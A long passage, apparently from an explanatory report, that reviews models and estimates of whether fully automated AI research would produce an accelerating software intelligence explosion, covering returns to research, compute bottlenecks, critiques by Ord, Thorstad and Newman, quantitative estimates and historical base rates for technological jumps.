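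The value of r also doesn't determine how fast the loop starts. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, then even with r = 0.5 the first three doublings would take one, two and four months. Software would become eight times as efficient in seven months, although the loop was already fading. Whether r is above 1 determines whether progress accelerates, but a short, decelerating burst could still be very disruptive.

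### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running themselves. A common way to model this gives AI labour a weight a, between 0 and 1, and gives experiment compute the remaining weight:

research per month ∝ (AI labour)ᵃ × (experiment compute)¹⁻ᵃ.

If a is 0.5, doubling the labour without adding chips raises the rate of research by only about 41%. Each doubling of S now makes research only 2ᵃ times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up only if a × r is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, every doubling takes 12 months, and the explosion in the first row of the table becomes steady growth. If a is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

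The formula could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that a company can always make up for missing experiments with enough extra thinking. If only an experiment can settle some questions, the fixed supply of chips caps the pace of research, however many AI researchers there are. But better software can reduce the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have done this before, and they treat it as one of several plausible ways around the shortage of compute. If the number of experiments per chip rose in proportion to S, both inputs would double whenever S doubled, and the threshold would return to r = 1.

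### When people still do part of the work

The basic equation applies to full automation, but companies will automate their research gradually. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, software engineer Steve Newman suggests as a rule of thumb that AI able to do half the tasks in AI research is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, because people can move to the other half. AI able to do 90% of the tasks is like having ten times as many researchers. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work in negligible time, research can go up to 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

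While f, the share of the work that AI does, stays the same, further improvements in AI speed up the whole job less and less. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast as people would, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. At a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes about 9.2 times as fast, and no further improvement can make it more than ten times as fast. With automation fixed at that level, the feedback soon dies out and leaves a one-off speed-up.

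Raising f makes much more difference, especially as it approaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come as AI took over the last few tasks, and the tests of general-purpose models suggest that research judgement would be among them.

Newman's rule also assumes that people can switch to whatever work is left. A company that has automated its programming can't usefully assign a thousand former programmers to choosing research directions, so the gain from partial automation may be smaller than 1/(1 − f). At full automation, progress is limited by chips rather than people, and Newman roughly estimates that the effective number of people working on AI might rise a hundredfold.

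### Ord's analysis of the feedback loop

The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because a new version can help with the next change only once it is in use. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this difference matters a lot for the most extreme forecasts.

He starts from an equation that economists often use:

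rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ,

where A is some measure of AI ability and k is a constant. If p is 0, A grows in a straight line. If p is 1, it grows exponentially. If p is greater than 1, it grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. (Ord writes the exponent as r, but it is not the returns to research. In terms of those returns, p = 2 − 1/r, so p passes 1 exactly when r does.)

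Ord derives p from the economist Charles Jones's theory of how ideas grow. Jones's equation includes two effects that slow research. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Later ideas are also harder to find than earlier ones, and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises. If AI software supplies the researchers, p equals 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, so the extra researchers must outweigh the extra difficulty even though some of their work duplicates that of others.

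In this equation, all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord argues that this link is an accident of the formula. If the rate of improvement were proportional to A × log A, for example, A would grow as an exponential of an exponential and still be finite on every date. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is a rare exception when growth is smooth, but it becomes the normal case once the model includes the time that each cycle takes.

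Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. If it is fixed at, say, three months, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity however large the gains are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times shrink too slowly and their total grows without limit. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total is finite, and even a fixed gain in each cycle produces a singularity.

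The different assumptions lead to quite different paths:

| Gain in each cycle | Time for each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as with human research | A tenth of what it was | One-off speed-up: the same curve, ten times as fast |
| A fixed amount | Falls to a minimum and stays there | Growth in a straight line |
| A fixed percentage | Falls to a minimum and stays there | Steady exponential growth |
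| A percentage that rises without limit | Fixed | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| Any gains that add up without limit | Shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite | Singularity |

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but he expects such short feedback loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes. Better methods for the main training run take months to have an effect, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

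Training time could impose such a minimum. If every new model needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, although each might bring more than one doubling. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training could make the runs progressively shorter. This would help, but a company that used a doubling in training efficiency to halve the length of a run would get an equally capable model sooner instead of a better one.

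Ord finds it quite plausible that self-improvement would settle into the state in the third row of the table, and he uses this to sketch a possible history of an intelligence explosion. At first, human research drives exponential growth. As AI takes over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

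The ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence. Ord lists several lower ones, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, gaps in the available training data, and limitations in the AI that started the process. The equation S = Iʳ cannot represent any of them, because it lets S grow for ever even when returns are very poor. A crude way to add a ceiling is to let r fall. Suppose r is 2 for the first five doublings and 0.5 afterwards. Growth would look explosive during those five doublings, which would take 34 months in all and make the software 32 times as efficient. It would then fade, with the next three doublings taking 6, 12 and 24 months.

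Ord therefore concludes that a singularity is harder to reach than the economic models suggest, and that the default form of explosive growth is faster than exponential but always finite. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He also points out that such models usually measure efficiency rather than intelligence. They describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which he treats as something like a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

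### Do gains in intelligence carry over to design?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is that design ability rises in step with intelligence. This is roughly the claim that a loop stays at or above the threshold. He defended it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing's design ability was greater by a relatively small amount, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers concluded that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10% in the next generation.

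In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes two objections to this argument. The paper disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His first objection is that the Turing example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easiest improvements. A sceptic can accept that returns were excellent then and still expect them to fall later.

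Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, as he does elsewhere. Thorstad answers that the Turing example would still fail, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

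This second objection is weaker than it was in 2024. Current models write and test code for AI research, so researchers can now measure design ability directly, for example with swap tests between earlier and later improvers, instead of relying on an analogy with Turing. The first objection still applies, because one good result is weak evidence about the tenth round of improvement.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, but his argument applies to sceptics' claims as well. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the returns at every level of ability, and researchers can measure them only over the range AI has already covered. Without strong assumptions about the formula, they can't confirm that an explosion is under way from a run of increasing returns, or rule one out from a run of diminishing returns. Ord would still count such measurements as evidence, and he also suggests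 looking at how the returns are changing and how far companies could shorten the generation time.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that rapid growth would last:

- Very fast growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow down the whole process.
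- Growth eventually meets physical limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The second reason bears most directly on r. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

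However, the growth models already account for rising difficulty, as Thorstad acknowledges. When r is 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, and progress still speeds up. The outcome depends on how fast the difficulty rises, and one of Thorstad's own examples shows that it can rise quite slowly. He cites a finding that the research effort needed for each doubling in chip capacity increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. A self-improving loop could handle an increase of up to 100% per doubling without slowing down. In the basic equation, r for chips would have been about 5.

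This means that "ideas get harder to find" is not by itself a reason to expect a loop to fade. It does not mean that r for AI software is near 5. Chip progress also needed enormous factories, and Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected it to end within the decade. Eth and Davidson's estimates suggest that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

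Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks uses the same arithmetic as partial automation. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can be at most ten times as fast. He thinks some steps, such as mining materials and building factories, will be hard to speed up. This is a good argument against a loop that depends on new hardware. It is less relevant to a loop that improves only software on existing chips, where experiments and training runs are the more likely bottlenecks. A tenfold limit would still allow very fast progress.

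Physical limits will eventually stop growth. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord accepts that growth has limits, and says he isn't sure anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. But he notes that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting level, a hyperbola could fit for only a short time and still cover most of the increase.

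Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times, but he doubts anybody would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, also suggests that machine design may have diminishing returns like those in chess. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would rise only slightly faster than a straight line.

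Ord shows that the chess evidence depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, used in chess and Go, are a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, so progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in those odds. Nothing about chess makes either scale the right one, so a straight line on a graph of ratings does not show that returns are poor.

The basic equation avoids the problem in another way, because S measures how much AI work the chips can do, not how intelligent the AI is. Doubling efficiency therefore doubles the number of AI researchers by definition. But a thousand extra copies of a mediocre researcher may not be able to replace one very good one, so Thorstad's objection still has some force for research that depends on rare insight.

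He challenged his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced later, is now the obvious candidate, but Ord warns against relying on it for this purpose. A model that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, even if it still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

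Thorstad reasonably demands extraordinary evidence for the claim he is attacking. Some of its defenders imagine machines as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A self-improvement loop can speed up for five doublings and then fade without coming close to that level. That is a much weaker claim and needs much less evidence, so his paper is a better argument against unlimited growth than against a fast loop that lasts a year or two.

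### Newman's argument that difficulty may keep pace

Newman makes a more modest case than Thorstad. He accepts that AI able to improve AI creates a feedback loop, and denies only that the loop must be explosive. As AI becomes more able, the next improvement becomes harder to find, and this added difficulty may offset the gain in ability. In the basic equation, this means r might be 1 or less.

He explains this with a story about a manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, earns more and does more research, until it makes everything on Earth. No real company has managed this, because a dollar of research may bring back less than a dollar. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets, and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The firm can put those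 savings into more research, but they are much too small to pay for the next round.

Newman gives several reasons why AI research might go the same way at around human level. Models learn largely from human writing, which is unlikely to take them far past human ability. The virtual researchers would have more ideas than computing power to test them. He also raises the possibility that some principle of complexity makes intelligence much harder to increase beyond the human level. He could imagine progress doubling in speed for several years, or self-improvement only maintaining the existing pace for a while, as expensive new manufacturing methods did for chips.

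Newman wrote this when GPT-4 was a leading model and, as far as he knew, AI did only routine coding and some preparation of training data. Parts of it are now out of date. Developers train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes the models less dependent on human writing, and agents run whole series of experiments. One sign he suggested watching for was AI moving up to work such as optimising training algorithms. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program is at least a limited example. Newman considered this sign necessary but not sufficient for a takeoff, so its appearance does not refute him.

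The main sign he proposed was the pace of improvement compared with the growth in research spending. He argued that if AI progress continues only because spending grows exponentially, that is evidence against a takeoff, since spending must eventually level off. But the basic equation suggests that rising spending counts against a takeoff only if it grows at least as fast as the software improves. Chip research also needed exponentially growing effort, yet capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. That would have been more than enough for a self-sustaining loop if the chips had been doing the research.

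## Estimates of the returns to AI research and of the limit set by compute

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated, by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Most central estimates for AI are a little above 1, the point at which a loop would speed up, but the ranges extend well below 1. The estimates also come from years when researchers' compute was growing rapidly, and a loop running on existing chips would not have that growth.

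### Estimating r from past progress

When research input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the ratio of two doubling times:

r = (doubling time of research input) / (doubling time of efficiency).

If research input doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, r is 1.5.

Researchers measure gains in AI efficiency by choosing a level of performance and working out how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, collected several such estimates. For language models, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. For image recognition, Epoch estimated a doubling time of 9 months and OpenAI estimated 16. OpenAI also found a doubling time of 25 days for the video game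 Dota, but this came from a rougher analysis of a shorter period.

Epoch measured research input in image recognition by counting authors whose papers touched on both computer vision and deep learning. This gave a median r of 1.4 (5th percentile 0.8, 95th percentile 2.4). Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central estimates for four other fields and add their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

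| Field | Central estimate of r | Relevance to current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Uses deep learning, as language models do |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Uses deep learning, but measures savings in data rather than compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs studied did not use deep learning |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | Mostly a different kind of software |
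| Linear programming | 1.1 | Mostly a different kind of software |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough |

The last figure is the typical algorithm's improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution.

They then adjust for gains that these figures leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds add to the gains from better training, and might double r. New capabilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4 for AI software today, which they reduce to about 0.5 to 2 for a loop in which the number of chips stays fixed. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold, so whether r exceeds the threshold depends more on judgement than on the original measurement.

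*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took ever more research effort, as summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). This finding alone does not rule out a self-improvement loop, since the chip figures that implied an r of about 5 come from the 2020 study. But returns have fallen more steeply in most fields than in software, and AI software may come to resemble those fields as researchers use up the easier improvements.

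### Why the range is so wide

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates for Epoch AI by counting published papers. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Language models have the highest value, but the ranges for the three fields overlap a lot.

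Ho and Whitfill have limited confidence in their data. Their count of papers about language leaves out relevant research from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would not solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language. For research output, only an average rate of improvement is available, not a detailed history, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

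Small errors in these rates can move r across the threshold. Suppose efficiency doubles every 9 months. If the relevant research effort doubles every 12 months, r is about 1.3, but if it doubles every 8 months, r is about 0.9. Nobody knows the amount of relevant research well enough to tell these cases apart.

As a check, Ho and Whitfill used data from OpenAI instead of counting papers. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they estimated that software efficiency grew about threefold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, their estimate of its share of research spending, which puts r at about 0.96. This measure has the opposite flaw of leaving out academics and other companies. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

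The model may also be a poor guide. Economists wrote it for whole economies, in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas a software explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. The model sets no hard limit on how much work can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also counts the number of AI copies without accounting for how intelligent they are.

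*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models how better technology makes AI research cheaper to run and how it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which may matter more than either effect.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which leaves AI labour with a weight a of one third. Progress then speeds up only if a × r is greater than 1, so r would have to be above 3. All of their own estimates of r are below 3.

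That calculation assumes a fixed elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a company that minimises its costs responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so extra labour can largely make up for missing compute, and complements when σ is below 1, so a shortage of one limits how useful the other can be.

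Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on σ if the number of chips stays fixed:

- If σ is above 1, a loop speeds up when r is above 1, as in the basic equation.
- If σ is exactly 1, the weighted formula applies, and a × r has to be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on useful research effort. A loop can then speed up only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

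In the last case, even a human research team of constant size would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An estimate of σ could therefore be more informative than a slightly better estimate of r.

They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in the price of labour relative to compute with changes in research compute per employee. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had bought far more of it per person. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

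Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Small trials may not reveal what works in large models, so researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the latest training runs. The second version therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford rather than its total compute. Although compute became cheaper, training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

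Data from the same companies over the same years therefore support opposite conclusions. There is some reason to doubt the first version, because a correct estimate should not have changed when the size of training runs was added. But the second version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the estimate of σ would not change, but if the true ratio drifted over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong.

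Eth and Davidson give practical reasons to expect substitution. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also learn more from small trials, though people already do this. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small trials does not change the threshold, so it would help a loop to speed up only if AI systems kept getting better at it.

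The second version of the estimate seems to me a serious warning rather than evidence of a hard limit.

 

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed for a similar reason. The limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do need more.

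### Gains that may depend on larger training runs

A shortage of compute could also limit progress by making better algorithms less useful. Some methods improve large models a lot but small models only a little. If such methods account for much of the past improvement, r partly reflects growth in compute and would be lower on a fixed set of chips.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithms for the main training run became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. At those rates, efficiency would double in about 21 months at small scale and about 9 months at frontier scale.

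Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. A loop could keep inventing better algorithms and have no computer large enough to benefit from them.

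Past researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute. They had little reason to look for the best use of a fixed amount. AI researchers without new chips could concentrate on small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible, but only if research shifts towards small training runs.

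Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from using a few methods whose benefits depend on scale in ever larger models. If so, even an accurate estimate of the past rate of software progress could be misleading when extrapolated to an automated laboratory.

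### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned much of what they can from theory and historical data, and that experiments are now the best way to learn more. For example, a company could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare what they discover. Researchers could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones, and separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

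They do not claim that experiments would settle the matter. A test at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have. Even with the results, predicting what happens far outside the range tested would require a model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could run the experiment more cheaply by using AI labour instead of human labour, or could simply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling both would double progress but doubling either alone would barely help, labour and compute are probably complements. Managers' guesses would be much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but a company could collect them quickly.

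### How strong the feedback loops are now

Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask a slightly different question from the one r is used to answer. Fully automated research does not exist yet, so they estimate whether AI's present contribution is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing.

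Their models include four channels of feedback:

1. Existing algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find.
2. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. This is the core loop.
3. More efficient ways of running models let the same chips do more AI research.
4. More capable models bring in money, which pays for more chips and data.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities at its steps, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up research by 0.8%, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

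For their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues set the slower economic channel aside and use this condition:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1.

They set the first term at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Their value of 6.5 means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

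They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would need to be. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart. They assume that uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output, rose over this period from 1, meaning no gain, to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, uplift grew by about 9% a point. At 15% a point, it would have reached about 9. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but appear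 to be strengthening.

The calculation is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper's review of the evidence includes an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, including improvements beyond the main training run. Replacing the assumed tripling with that figure, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the loop's 9% would exceed it.

Other errors would bias the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold uplift very likely too high. The uplift also applies to human tasks, while research needs compute as well. If labour has half the weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output, or about 4% per point. Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding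 models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% rate is also an average over more than a year of releases, so it is better evidence about the average since early 2025 than about the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% a point, well above the threshold. There is no evidence that the gain was that concentrated, but Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more than the ones before.

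Some evidence suggests that the third channel is weak. In a METR experiment, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding further improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's results came from a single run, but they are consistent with agents finding the easy improvements quickly and then struggling to find the rest.

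Even a loop that passes the threshold may stay above it only for a while, because AI may improve some parts of training and leave others as a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think narrow abilities, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate at first than the broad abilities that matter to most of the economy. Faster progress in narrow abilities could greatly speed up some AI research without producing an AI that is good at everything.

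The paper came out in September 2026, so it does not take account of METR's November assessment of Anthropic. It lists the data that would improve the estimate most, including how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

### How large and fast a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the point when AI has taken over all AI research at one company. They assume that 30 equally able AI researchers replace each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assume that the company's compute stays fixed from then on and that people do not pause the work to check or understand it.

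Their simulation draws four inputs at random, many times over:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace | 11 years |
| Gain in the pace of progress from extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

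The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because AI researchers duplicate work and must share the same compute. Surveys and a simple model suggested speed-ups of 10 to 28 times, but Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median.

They reach their value of r by adjusting Epoch's estimate for computer vision:

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
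| Epoch's estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

This r already allows for the shortage of compute, so the threshold for acceleration is 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter for the lack of new experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation reduces it by two thirds. The larger cut would lower r from 4 to about 1.3 at that step and to about 0.75 at the next, so the loop would slow down from the start.

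Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations while growing up and learning a profession, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researchers would take about 10²⁸. Matching human efficiency would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100. They multiply this by a further 10,000 to 10 billion for ways in which software could learn better than a brain, such as better data and fewer physical constraints, but admit that this part involves a lot of guesswork. The largest gain in training efficiency they found in the historical data was about 100-fold, over three years.

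In each run of the simulation, every doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, and r falls gradually to zero as software approaches its limits. The results for total AI progress, measured against the recent pace, are as follows:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

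Davidson and Houlden do not rank the inputs by influence, but some arithmetic shows that the initial speed-up has the most influence in the middle of the range. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year of software progress at eight times the old pace would bring four years of total progress, even if it never sped up further. With the median values of r and p, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and this reduction shrinks as r falls. The estimated 60% chance of three years' progress in one year therefore depends mostly on what a huge new workforce could do, and only partly on compounding.

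Ten years of progress in one year requires software to be far from its limits and r to stay high until software nears them. They single out the distance to those limits as especially uncertain, and it matters most for these extreme outcomes. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or a completely new approach to AI.

Allowing for the time it takes to train new models barely changes the results, because the simulated company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. A version in which AI takes over research gradually also gives similar results. Both versions still assume that σ is 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. The simulation overestimates the speed of progress if experiments and labour are strong complements, and underestimates it if the company keeps buying chips, which Davidson and Houlden think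 likely.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of an accelerating software explosion at between 30% and 60%, if hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it. Their estimate applies only once AI can do all AI research, so it does not give the probability that AI will get that far.

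## What history suggests about sudden jumps and takeoff speed

Eth and Davidson's estimate comes from modelling AI research. A forecaster can also set aside the details of AI and ask how often similar things have happened before. The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had the outcome, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how arguments over which reference class AI belongs to can turn into "reference class tennis". One side says takeoff will be slow because AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because AI is an evolutionary step like the one from apes to humans. The essay parodies these arguments by having the two sides compare AI to a turtle, because computers have hard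 cases, and to a tiger, because AI is dangerous.

Four kinds of historical precedent come up most often in debates about takeoff speed: sudden jumps in technology, technologies that help make themselves, shifts in the growth of the world economy, and the evolution of humans.

### Sudden jumps in technology

The most systematic data on jumps are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last updated substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. The test for a jump works as follows:

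1. Choose a measure and collect its historical records.
2. Work out how fast it had been improving.
3. For each new record, calculate how many years of progress at the old rate it represents, and subtract the years that actually passed.
4. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it. If so, the jump is "robust".

For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. At that rate it would have taken 100 years to reach 800, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early.

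AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were of at least a century. Only ten events produced a jump that was both robust and at least a century in size. Several base rates follow from the same data:

| Measure | Large, robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Share of trends with at least one in the period studied | 32% |
| Share of new data points that were one | 1.4% |
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 |

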